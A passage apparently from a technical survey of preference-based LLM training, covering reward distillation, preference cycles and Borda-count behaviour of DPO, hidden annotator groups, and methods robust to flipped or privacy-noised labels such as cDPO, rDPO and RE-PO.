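$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2) - \big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

The pairs in this loss need no preference labels. The developer can compute all the reward model's scores in advance, so training the policy is almost as simple as with DPO. The reward model can also be larger than the policy, since it isn't needed after training.

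This solves the problem of unbounded gaps, because a reward model gives finite scores and training stops changing the policy once it matches them. Developers can also regularize the reward model directly, which is harder with a policy's implicit rewards. Fisch and colleagues cite earlier findings that separate reward models are more accurate than DPO's implicit ones and generalize better.

Responses that were never compared are harder to handle. The distillation loss depends only on differences between rewards, so if a developer reuses the original pairs, C's probability in the example is as undetermined as before. Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation finds the optimal policy for $\hat r$ if the training pairs include every possible pair of responses. A developer can approximate this condition by generating many unlabelled responses and scoring them with the reward model. The data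 then determine the policy, but the policy's quality depends on how accurately the reward model scores responses that no annotator has seen. If it gives C a reward of 1 instead of 0, the policy generates C 19% of the time instead of 8%.

To guard against such errors, Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version, which trains the policy to improve on the reference model even under the least favourable of several plausible reward models. In practice, this adds a penalty $\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ to the loss. In this direction, the divergence becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to anything the reference model might write, so the penalty keeps gaps finite even when added directly to DPO.

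The penalty also determines the probabilities of responses that were never compared. In the example with comparisons only between A and B, adding a very small penalty to the DPO loss selects the policy that writes C 20% of the time, as often as the reference model does. This policy's net score is 0.845, which isn't optimal, but leaving a response's probability unchanged is a reasonable default when there is no evidence about it, and the developer has chosen that default deliberately.

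Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on summarization with biased data. They selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Distillation, especially the pessimistic version, did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data. A reward model, treated as the source of true preferences, labeled the pairs and graded the results, which may have made the task easier for a method that learns a reward model first.

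## Whether preferences are consistent enough for a reward score

Better coverage and extra labels can recover a reward only if people's preferences follow one. They can fail to in three ways:

- One person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.
- A group's majority preferences may form a cycle even though every member has a consistent ranking.
- Preferences may form a clear ranking, but with log-odds that don't add up. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A beating C must equal those of A beating B plus those of B beating C.

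No reward can reproduce a preference cycle, in which people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. If there are no cycles, but the log-odds of preferring A to B and B to C don't sum to the log-odds of preferring A to C, the preferences conflict with the Bradley-Terry formula, though some reward can still rank every response correctly.

The Infinite Preference Model can't represent cycles either, because it gives each response a single reward. Huang and colleagues make this point about energy-based preference models generally. A person with cyclic preferences over all the responses has no overall favourite, so the model has nothing to fit. If everyone in a group has consistent preferences, each person has a favourite, and the model can match any distribution of favourites by setting each response's reward to the logarithm of the share of people who favour it. But those rewards may badly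 mispredict how people choose between two responses.

### Fitting a reward to a Condorcet cycle

In the earlier example of three people, two-thirds majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

Suppose a developer fits the Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair. For a reward gap $u$ in the direction of the majority, the average loss on a pair is

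$$f(u) = -\tfrac{2}{3}\log \sigma(u) - \tfrac{1}{3}\log \sigma(-u).$$

The loss $f(u)$ on each pair is lowest at a reward gap of $u = \ln 2$. But the gaps from A to B, B to C and C back to A must add up to zero, so they can't all equal $\ln 2$. Since $f$ is convex and the average gap is zero, the average loss over the three pairs is at least $f(0)$. The best fit therefore gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair. Its loss is 0.693 per comparison, against 0.637 for a model that predicts the correct two thirds.

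The Infinite Preference Model also gives the three responses equal rewards, because each is the favourite of one person. With either model, the optimal policy is the unchanged reference model. If the reference model writes A, B and C equally often, that policy is also the Nash equilibrium. A pairwise model would then predict the choices better but lead to the same policy.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, a reward that agrees with every majority exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. They also prove that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so it is enough to check triples.

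### Cycles in one person's choices

In 1969 Amos Tversky offered volunteers pairs of gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Neighbouring gambles differed so little in probability that some people chose the larger prize. When the same people compared the two extremes, the difference in probability was obvious and they chose the likelier win, so their choices formed a cycle. However, Tversky designed the gambles to produce this pattern and selected the 8 participants from 18 volunteers after a preliminary session.

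Repeated choices can also form a cycle because a person changes their mind. Someone might rank three gambles A > B > C on one day, B > C > A on the next and C > A > B on a third. Each day's ranking is consistent, but on two of the three days they rank A above B, on two B above C, and on two C above A, which is a Condorcet cycle. Many studies designed to find cyclic preferences produced data that fit this explanation.

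Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found stronger evidence using sets of three lotteries in which the first is likely to pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. The three sets of ratings in the earlier ordinal example have the same property. With these lotteries, cycles could be the most common pattern of preference, even after they considered explanations in which people have consistent preferences but choose with some randomness.

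These experiments show that individuals can have cyclic preferences, but not that they often have them about answers to a prompt. Ordinary preference datasets can't show how common such cycles are, because each response usually appears in only one pair. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences exists.

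### Cycles in groups of people

Elections provide much more data on groups. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others, in 98.69% of 1,070 Scottish council elections but in only 73.62% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service. A vote without a Condorcet winner doesn't always contain a cycle, since two options can tie, which is more likely in a small poll. Even when there is a Condorcet winner, the other options can still form a cycle.

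*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found a Condorcet winner among AI systems, meaning one that beats each of the others in pairwise comparisons, in each of three datasets. One dataset came from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between chatbot answers, and the others covered generated images and videos. Several stronger assumptions about the structure of preferences failed. These data compare whole systems by averaging over many prompts, so a system can beat every other overall even if people's preferences about individual answers are cyclic.

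### Cycles in the labels of model judges

Language models now supply many preference labels, and researchers can have them compare every pair. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested model judges on long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports a rate of 2.0% for GPT-4o's labels on the Nectar dataset, and fewer cycles with GPT-4o than with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Reasoning before the verdict made judges more accurate in pairwise comparisons but produced more cycles.

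Many of these cycles come from the order in which a judge reads the responses. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges, each with the article placed before or after the summaries. After the researchers removed verdicts that changed when the two summaries swapped places, at most 1.7% of the remaining triples were cyclic, and four of the eight combinations of judge and article position had no cycles. The filter probably also removed many close contests, in which cycles are most likely. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that position bias causes some cycles but not all. As a remedy, it compared every pair of systems and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results, which gave rankings closer to those of human voters.

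Cycles are also unevenly spread across documents. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four judges on summaries that eight systems wrote of 30 documents. The median document had no cycles, and most of the cycles came from a few documents whose summaries differed only slightly in quality. Repairing the cycles barely changed the ranking of the systems.

Even a single judge can produce many cycles when it compares several closely matched systems. *Close and Sort* (2026) grouped 42 language models into six sets of seven with similar ability. Ten model judges compared the models in each set on 40 blocks of questions, giving 400 preference profiles per set, one for each judge and block. Depending on the set, between 29.5% and 40.25% of the profiles contained a cycle. The rate per triple may be much lower, because seven systems form 35 triples and a single cycle makes the whole profile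 cyclic.

### Why theory predicts more cycles

Liu and colleagues prove that cycles are almost certain when there are enough responses. In their model, each of $m \ge 3$ annotators independently draws a strict ranking of $n$ responses. The probability of at least one Condorcet cycle is then at least

$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. One version of the theorem assumes that all rankings are equally likely. The other uses the Plackett-Luce formula, with each response's weight between two fixed positive limits, and its constants depend on those limits and on $m$.

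A small case shows why the probability of a cycle grows so quickly. With three annotators and three equally good responses, a cycle occurs only if the annotators' rankings are the three rotations of one order, which has probability 1/18. A set of 300 responses contains 100 separate triples. The chance that none of them is cyclic is $(17/18)^{100}$, or 0.3%, so the set almost certainly contains a cycle. Even when the responses aren't equally good, fixed limits on the weights keep the chance of a cycle in each triple above some positive value.

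The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that the wider population has cyclic preferences. Under the Plackett-Luce formula, the share of the population that prefers A to B is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. The cycles arise when a small panel's rankings happen to be unrepresentative of the population. If A, B and C have the usual rewards of $\ln 4$, 0 and 0, three annotators form a cycle 1.8% of the time. With hundreds of annotators, A almost certainly beats both B and C, which rules out a cycle.

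A developer who wants to satisfy those particular annotators should treat the cycles as real. But most developers use annotators as a sample of future users. For these developers, the theorem describes sampling error, which a Bradley-Terry fit would average out.

Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and Liu and colleagues also report that about 6% of the possible mixtures of these rankings give a cycle. They treat every mixture as equally likely, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often real groups' preferences form a cycle.

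### What DPO learns when the log-odds don't add up

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model. For three responses, they add the log-odds around the triangle:

$$\text{curl} = \log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} + \log\frac{P(B \succ C)}{P(C \succ B)} + \log\frac{P(C \succ A)}{P(A \succ C)}.$$

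Under the Bradley-Terry model, each term in the curl is a reward difference, so the curl is zero. Wills and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the curl is zero for every triple, some reward fits the preferences exactly. Their overall measure, the triangle-curl $\mathcal{I}$, is the average squared curl over triples of randomly drawn responses.

The best least-squares reward for each response is its average log-odds against a random opponent. For a single triple, this reward's error on each of the three log-odds is a third of the curl. The second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, so the extra loss per comparison is at most $\frac{1}{8}(\text{curl}/3)^2$. For randomly drawn pairs, Wills and colleagues give a general upper bound of $\mathcal{I}/24$ plus a term for the limits of the network. A larger network can shrink that term but not $\mathcal{I}$. They also prove that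 the extra loss is at least a constant times $\mathcal{I}$ if the choice probabilities stay away from 0 and 1 and the model's scores are bounded.

The table applies this to three sets of preferences, assuming the same number of comparisons for each pair. The last column gives roughly how many comparisons a developer would need for a 50% chance of detecting the departure at the 5% significance level.

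| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Curl | Extra loss of the Bradley-Terry fit | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67% | 33% | 2.08 | 0.057 | 34 |
| 88% | 88% | 73% | 3.00 | 0.072 | 27 |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.002 | 880 |

The first row is the Condorcet cycle. The second row is a clear ranking, but the Bradley-Terry model fits it even less well. The model predicts 73% for A over B and for B over C, and 88% for A over C, so its strongest preference is for the pair where the actual preference is weakest. It still identifies the better response in every pair, so a high loss doesn't necessarily mean that the ranking is wrong.

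Preferences appear to be inconsistent in strength much more often than they form cycles. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested JEV, a model that judges pairs of statements, on every pair among 80 responses. Only 639 of the 82,160 triples (0.8%) were cyclic, compared with the 25% that random choices would give. The paper also tested a stricter condition: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The Bradley-Terry model implies this, as does any model that applies one increasing curve to reward differences, including Thurstone's. The condition failed in about 20% of the triples tested, but C usually beat A in fewer than 2%. The 20% includes small violations, so many of them may hardly affect a fit.

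These errors matter more for DPO than for best-of-N sampling, because DPO converts reward gaps into probabilities. Wills and colleagues prove that a low logistic loss guarantees good accuracy, meaning that the policy usually raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other response. They point out that this accuracy doesn't guarantee better text.

### DPO and the Borda count

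When no reward fits the preferences, DPO still produces a ranking, and a voting rule called the Borda count describes it. Under this rule, a response gets one point each time a voter ranks it above another response, so its score is its total number of pairwise wins.

If annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the responses by their total number of wins. At the maximum likelihood estimate, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Of any two responses, the one with the higher reward has a better predicted chance against every other response and a more than even chance against the one with the lower reward, so it must have more wins in total.

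This order can contradict the majority. Suppose 51% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 48% rank them B, C, A, and 1% rank them C, B, A. The majority preferences contain no cycle, and a majority prefers A to each of the other two responses.

| Comparison | Actual share | Bradley-Terry fit | Infinite Preference Model fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 33% | 52% |
| A over C | 51% | 69% | 98% |
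| B over C | 99% | 81% | 98% |

The Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first because B wins 148 contests for every 102 that A wins. The Infinite Preference Model ranks A first because it is fitted to people's first choices, and A is the first choice of 51%. In effect it follows plurality voting, in which only first choices count. The model also predicts that A nearly always beats C, although 49% of people prefer C.

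B may well be the better choice for a general assistant, because nobody ranks it last, while 49% of people rank A last. Wrongly predicting which response the majority prefers therefore doesn't always mean choosing the wrong response. A developer has to decide whether to favor a narrow majority or a widely acceptable compromise.

The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B by a reward gap of 2, and 40% prefer B by a gap of 6. A wins 53% of the comparisons, so DPO favours A, but the average reward favours B by 1.2. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO follows the Borda count for mixed groups like this, and that the average reward can't be learned from comparisons without annotator information. *The Sign Estimator* likewise argues that the standard fit gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones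 too little. This criticism assumes that reward units are comparable between people.

### When an extra vote backfires

Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, show that DPO is less like the Borda count than its ranking of responses suggests. They treat a training method as a rule that turns a reference distribution and a set of rankings into a new distribution. DPO ranks responses in the Borda order if every annotator gives a complete ranking and the reference model makes all the responses equally likely. With other reference models, adding an annotator can have a perverse effect on DPO's output.

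They show this with CoVal, an OpenAI dataset of 1,399 sets of human rankings. In each set, about 17 people on average ranked four responses. In one case, adding a person who ranked a response first cut that response's probability under DPO from 0.87 to 0.27. In another, adding a person who ranked a response last raised its probability from 0.07 to more than 0.99.

This can happen because a new ranking affects the fitted strengths of all the responses. A person who puts B first also ranks the other three, and this may raise a rival's strength by more than B's. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO raises the ratio of the two strengths to the tenth power, so a change of about 0.3 in the reward gap is enough to produce the fall from 0.87 to 0.27. The reference model in that case gave one response nearly all the probability. Holliday and colleagues found only negligible violations when the reference probabilities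 were equal.

They looked for violations in the sets where one person could change a response's probability by at least 0.01. There were between 13 and 332 such sets, depending on the settings. Between 14% and 20% of them had a DPO violation at $\beta = 0.1$, and up to about 22% did at $\beta = 0.5$. The sets with violations made up at most about 5% of all the sets. Actual DPO training reproduced virtually all the violations the theory predicted.

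Nash learning can also lower a response's probability when someone moves it up in their ranking and nothing else changes. DPO never does this, and neither does Nash learning if the KL coefficient is at least 1/8 when annotators rank all the responses, or at least 3/8 when they may leave some pairs uncompared. The original Nash learning experiments reported results with a coefficient of 0.008. In one CoVal example with a coefficient of 0.01, moving a response up reduced its probability from 0.59 to 0.45. Such drops occurred in about 5% of the sensitive sets at 0.01 and in none at 0.1.

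The order of training can also affect the result of Nash learning. If a developer trains on one group's rankings and then on another's, using the first result as the new reference model, DPO ends at the same policy in either order. With Nash learning, the final policy may differ because each response's win rate depends on the policy it faces. Holliday and colleagues measured this difference by total variation distance, where 1 means that the two policies never write the same response. At a coefficient of 0.01, the distance was at least 0.01 in 18% to 21% of the CoVal sets, and the median among those sets was at least 0.35. Nash learning can therefore represent cycles, but its result is less predictable when a developer trains in stages.

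IPO comes closer to a true Borda rule. When annotators rank every response, its optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its Borda score, with the scores scaled by the number of responses and annotators. Holliday and colleagues also give a version with a fixed scale, in which an extra first-place vote never lowers a response's probability.

### Hidden groups of annotators

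An even split between two responses may mean that everyone is indifferent, or that two groups have opposite preferences. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that pairwise choices can't always distinguish these cases, even with infinitely many annotators, if each makes only one comparison. They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response. If half the people have weights $w$ and the other half have the opposite weights $-w$, every comparison splits evenly:

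$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(-t) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $t$ is the reward gap for the first half. This is true for any $w$, including zero, so the data can't show whether people disagree at all.

Choices among three responses can distinguish disagreement from indifference when pairwise comparisons can't. Suppose A is formal, B is in between and C is casual. Half the people give A, B and C rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when each person picks one of the three by Luce's rule, A and C each get 44% of the choices and B gets 12%. If everyone were indifferent, each would get a third.

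Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from economics which shows that one choice among three options per person is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires infinitely many people, enough variety in the features, and rewards that are linear in those features, so it doesn't guarantee that a modest dataset of three-way choices will reveal every group. It does show that collecting more one-off pairwise comparisons can't solve the problem.

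EM-DPO is a proposed method for datasets that record who made each choice. It alternates between estimating the probability that each annotator belongs to each group and training a separate policy for each group, weighting annotators by those probabilities. A second algorithm combines the policies into one that limits the largest loss to any group.

A dataset that shows disagreement may not show its cause. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that forced pairwise choices can hide indifference, so split votes may reflect lasting differences between people, ties that people had no way to record, or both.

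A general preference model doesn't help when two opposed groups of annotators split evenly on every pair. The correct prediction for each pair is then 50%, which a Bradley-Terry model also gives if all rewards are equal. To serve both groups, a developer needs annotator identities or choices among more than two responses.

### How large a departure justifies a general preference model

Scoring responses with the General Preference Model takes little compute, but training it requires enough data to distinguish real preference cycles from errors, and reaching a Nash equilibrium means generating new responses in every round of training.

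The table of curls suggests that departures from a reward score are worth modelling when they are large. A Condorcet cycle with two-thirds majorities can be detected after a few dozen comparisons of the same three responses. If each majority is 60 to 40, the cycle is hard to detect without nearly 900 comparisons, and correcting for it would improve the loss by only 0.002. A preference model can use fewer labels for each triple by pooling evidence from similar prompts, but only if the same kind of departure recurs across those prompts.

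If there is a Condorcet winner, Nash learning without a KL penalty settles on it even when other responses form a cycle, and a reward that ranks it first would give the same policy. A general preference model therefore changes the outcome mainly when the best responses form a cycle, or when the Borda count ranks a response other than the Condorcet winner first.

For labels from a single good model judge, the evidence is against using a more complex model that allows preference cycles. Cycles are rare once the judge's verdicts no longer depend on the order in which responses are shown, and they mostly involve responses of similar quality. The case for such a model is stronger when many people with different priorities compare closely matched answers, especially on questions of opinion.

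Wills and colleagues leave an estimator of the triangle-curl to future work, so developers have no standard test for deciding in advance whether preferences are consistent enough for a reward score. A developer can run a rough test by taking the three best responses to each of a sample of prompts and asking annotators to compare every pair, in both orders and more than once. If new annotators' answers to the same comparisons show the same cycles, the cycles are unlikely to be noise.

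## What wrong labels and extreme probabilities do to each model

Even when people's preferences follow a reward exactly, some recorded labels will be wrong because annotators misread responses or click the wrong button. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu et al., 2025) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of pairs in modern preference datasets may have corrupted or inconsistent labels. The simplest model of such errors reverses each label with the same probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of the prompt and responses.

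### Random flips

If A truly beats B with probability $p$, its recorded share of wins is

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

As long as the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the better response still wins most of the recorded comparisons. The order of the responses therefore stays the same, but the sizes of the gaps between them change. The table shows the effect of a 20% flip rate.

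| True probability | Recorded probability | True log-odds | Recorded log-odds | Share of the gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 54% |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 2.94 | 1.21 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

In the usual three-response example, A's gap over B and C falls from 1.39 to 0.75. A policy trained with DPO on these labels writes A 68% of the time instead of 80%, and its net score is 0.876 instead of 0.916. A smaller $\beta$ would correct this policy, but it wouldn't work when the true gaps differ in size, because large gaps shrink more than small ones.

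The flipped data also no longer follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose three responses have rewards of $\ln 16$, $\ln 4$ and 0. The recorded log-odds are 0.75 for each neighbouring pair and 1.18 for the best against the worst, but the Bradley-Terry model requires 1.51 for that last pair. By the bound of Wills and colleagues, this misfit adds less than 0.002 to the loss per comparison, and it does far less harm than the shrinkage.

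In IPO, flipped labels shrink all the fitted gaps by the same factor. The gaps are proportional to differences in win rates, and flipping labels at rate $\varepsilon$ multiplies every difference by $1-2\varepsilon$. With enough data, a developer who tunes $\beta$ therefore gets the same policy from flipped labels as from clean ones, without knowing $\varepsilon$.

Sun and colleagues simulated annotators who erred mostly on close pairs, and the Bradley-Terry model still holds under such errors. A careless annotator who flips labels at random also gets easy pairs wrong, and those errors compress large gaps.

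### Corrections that need the flip rate

Write the DPO loss as $\ell(u) = -\log \sigma(u)$, where $u$ is again the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses. A developer who knows $\varepsilon$ can fit the recorded probabilities directly by minimizing

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(u) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-u)\big].$$

This exact likelihood is itself a valid preference model, with a curve that levels off at $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. Two simpler losses are more common. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, smooths the labels:

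$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-u).$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the sign of the second term and rescale:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-u)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The rDPO paper proves that the average of this robust DPO (rDPO) loss over random label flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels. It criticizes the other two losses, cDPO and the exact likelihood, as biased estimates of the clean loss. This bias is a serious fault in cDPO but not in the exact likelihood, which still has its minimum at the true gap.

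The table compares the losses at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The fitted gap is for a pair with a true probability of 0.95. The other columns give the weight on an update that makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

| Loss | Fitted gap (true gap 2.94) | Weight at $u = 5$ | Weight at $u = 0$ | Weight at $u = -5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.21 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| cDPO | 0.67 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
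| rDPO | 2.94 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| Exact likelihood | 2.94 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

cDPO shrinks the gap further, as if someone had flipped the labels a second time. Its benefit is that gaps stay finite. When a pair has only one label, cDPO stops at a gap of $\ln 4$, while DPO's gap keeps growing. rDPO recovers the true gap on average, but its weight never falls below one third, so on a pair with one label it widens the gap even faster than DPO does. The exact likelihood gives almost no weight to a label that the policy strongly contradicts.

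Both cDPO and rDPO assume one known flip rate for every pair. Developers have to guess this rate or tune it on held-out data, and rDPO is sensitive to a guess that is too high. If the true rate is 10%, a response with a true probability of 0.95 wins 86% of recorded comparisons. If the developer sets $\varepsilon = 0.2$, rDPO's target probability becomes $(0.86-0.2)/0.6 = 1.10$, which no finite gap can produce.

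Even using the right flip rate $\varepsilon$ doesn't restore the information lost to wrong labels. Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so guaranteeing the same accuracy takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%.

In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons to train GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, which a sentiment classifier then scored. DPO averaged 0.99 when trained on clean labels and 0.88 when 40% of the labels were flipped. On the flipped labels, cDPO scored 0.83, IPO 0.82 and rDPO 0.99. The setting favoured rDPO, because the researchers had kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment and had flipped the labels at random themselves.

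They also trained Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic dialogues, whose error rate is unknown. With $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, DPO by 45.8% and cDPO by 39.2%. They chose 0.1 because it suited rDPO and didn't tune it separately for cDPO.

### Estimating which labels are wrong

RE-PO estimates the reliability of labels during training. Let $\eta_k$ be the probability that annotator $k$ gives the correct label, and $p$ the policy's current probability that the chosen response is better. The method alternates between two steps. First it computes the probability that each label is correct,

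$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)}.$$

Then it trains the policy on the recorded label with weight $w$ and on the reversed label with weight $1-w$, and resets $\eta_k$ to the average $w$ of that annotator's labels. With $\eta_k = 0.9$, $w$ is 0.9 if the policy gives the chosen response a 50% chance of being better. If the policy gives it only a 5% chance, $w$ falls to 0.32 and the reversed label gets more weight than the recorded one.

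With one annotator, this procedure maximizes the exact likelihood above, treating the flip rate as unknown. That rate is hard to estimate because a recorded share of 77% fits both a true probability of 0.95 with 20% flips and a true probability of 0.77 with none. Cao and colleagues prove that their estimates converge to the true reliability, but they assume the policy already predicts the true preferences correctly. Having several annotators helps because one who often disagrees with the others stands out.

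Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on pairs made from UltraFeedback prompts, treating all the labels as one annotator's. On Mistral 7B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 28.5% for DPO, 29.7% for DPO with label smoothing, 28.1% for rDPO and 35.5% for the RE-PO version of DPO. On Llama 3 8B, the figures were 40.8%, 41.3%, 37.3% and 44.1%, in the same order. The size of the gain depends on the settings, since other choices of the initial reliability and its update speed gave win rates between 30.1% and 33.4% on Mistral.

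These runs had no injected errors, so the win rates don't show how much of the gain comes from correcting mistakes. Cao and colleagues flipped labels only to check the reliability estimates, which closely followed the true values. On MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 identified people, the method raised Llama's win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%.

They also report gains for IPO, from 43.6% to 48.3% on Llama. But RE-PO has to turn each loss into a probability, which it does by applying the logistic function to the difference between the losses of the two possible labels. If $h$ is the difference between the log-ratios, IPO's squared errors give

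$$\Big(h + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 - \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 = \frac{2h}{\beta}.$$

The robust version of IPO is therefore a Bradley-Terry fit with a different $\beta$, and some of its gain may come from that change of loss.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limit on every method of this kind. Suppose a developer knows the true reward gap $d$ between two responses, and the pair's single label is equally likely to be intact or flipped. The best possible guess about whether the label was flipped is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is the probability that the worse response wins when the label is intact. Finding every flipped label among $n$ comparisons requires reward gaps of about $\ln n$. For 20,000 comparisons, this is a gap of 9.9, at which the better response wins 99.995% of the time when labels are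 intact.

Their method, RW-DPO, gives each label a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the label, 0.5 ignores it, and 0 reverses it. A penalty holds the weight at exactly 1 unless the policy contradicts the label strongly enough. They compared RW-DPO with cDPO and rDPO, which they gave the true flip rate, and with PLC-DPO. PLC-DPO splits each pair's loss among the possibilities that the label is correct, that it is flipped, and that the two responses are tied. They used each method to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives each method's win rate against DPO trained on the unflipped labels, as judged by a reward model.

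| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

cDPO did worse than DPO at every flip rate, as the double shrinkage predicts, and rDPO recovered only part of the loss. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO lost nothing as flips increased. *PLC-DPO* (2026) also reports the best results of the methods it compared at flip rates from 5% to 30%.

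Neither method did this by finding most of the wrong labels. The share of PLC-DPO's correction that fell on flipped pairs was no higher than chance. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, so they probably work partly as general regularization, which keeps any single label from influencing the policy too much.

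### Private and deliberately corrupted labels

A developer can protect annotators' privacy by randomly reversing each answer with probability $1/(e^b+1)$, where a smaller privacy budget $b$ means stronger protection. The flip rate is 27% for $b = 1$ and 38% for $b = 0.5$. Because the developer sets this rate, privacy noise is the one case in which rDPO's main assumption certainly holds.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, combine this noise with an adversary who inspects the data and sets up to a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels at will. They assume that rewards, or the policy's log-probabilities before normalization, are linear in known features. Let $c = 1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate from the privacy step. If the data cover all the features, the errors in the estimated weights are, up to constants,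 at most

$$\alpha + \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}} \quad \text{(corruption first)}, \qquad c\,\alpha + \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}} \quad \text{(privacy first)}.$$

The order matters because the correction for privacy noise magnifies every label by a factor of $c$, including those an adversary corrupts after the privacy step. With $b = 0.5$, $c$ is about 4.

More data shrinks the second term of each bound but not the first, so rDPO's guarantee against random flips doesn't extend to adversarial flips. For random flips alone, the analysis improves on the general bound of Chowdhury and colleagues, because halving the bound takes 4 times as many comparisons instead of 16.

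Zhou and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 Large on 1,697 synthetic pairs of financial advice, where the label favoured the lower-risk answer. Another language model compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training. At $b = 0.5$, rDPO won 65.8% of these comparisons and DPO won 60.4%. At $b = 0.1$, where the flip rate is 47.5%, rDPO won 59.0% and DPO won 55.4%. The standard deviation of rDPO's win rate over five runs was about five points at both settings, so its leads over DPO are suggestive at best.

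With $b = 0.5$ and 10% corruption, rDPO won 64.4% of the time when corruption came first and 58.6% when privacy came first. Much of this difference arises because the corruption step always left a label wrong, but a later privacy flip could correct it. As a result, about 40% of the labels were wrong with corruption first, and 44% with privacy first.

### Energy-Based Reward Models

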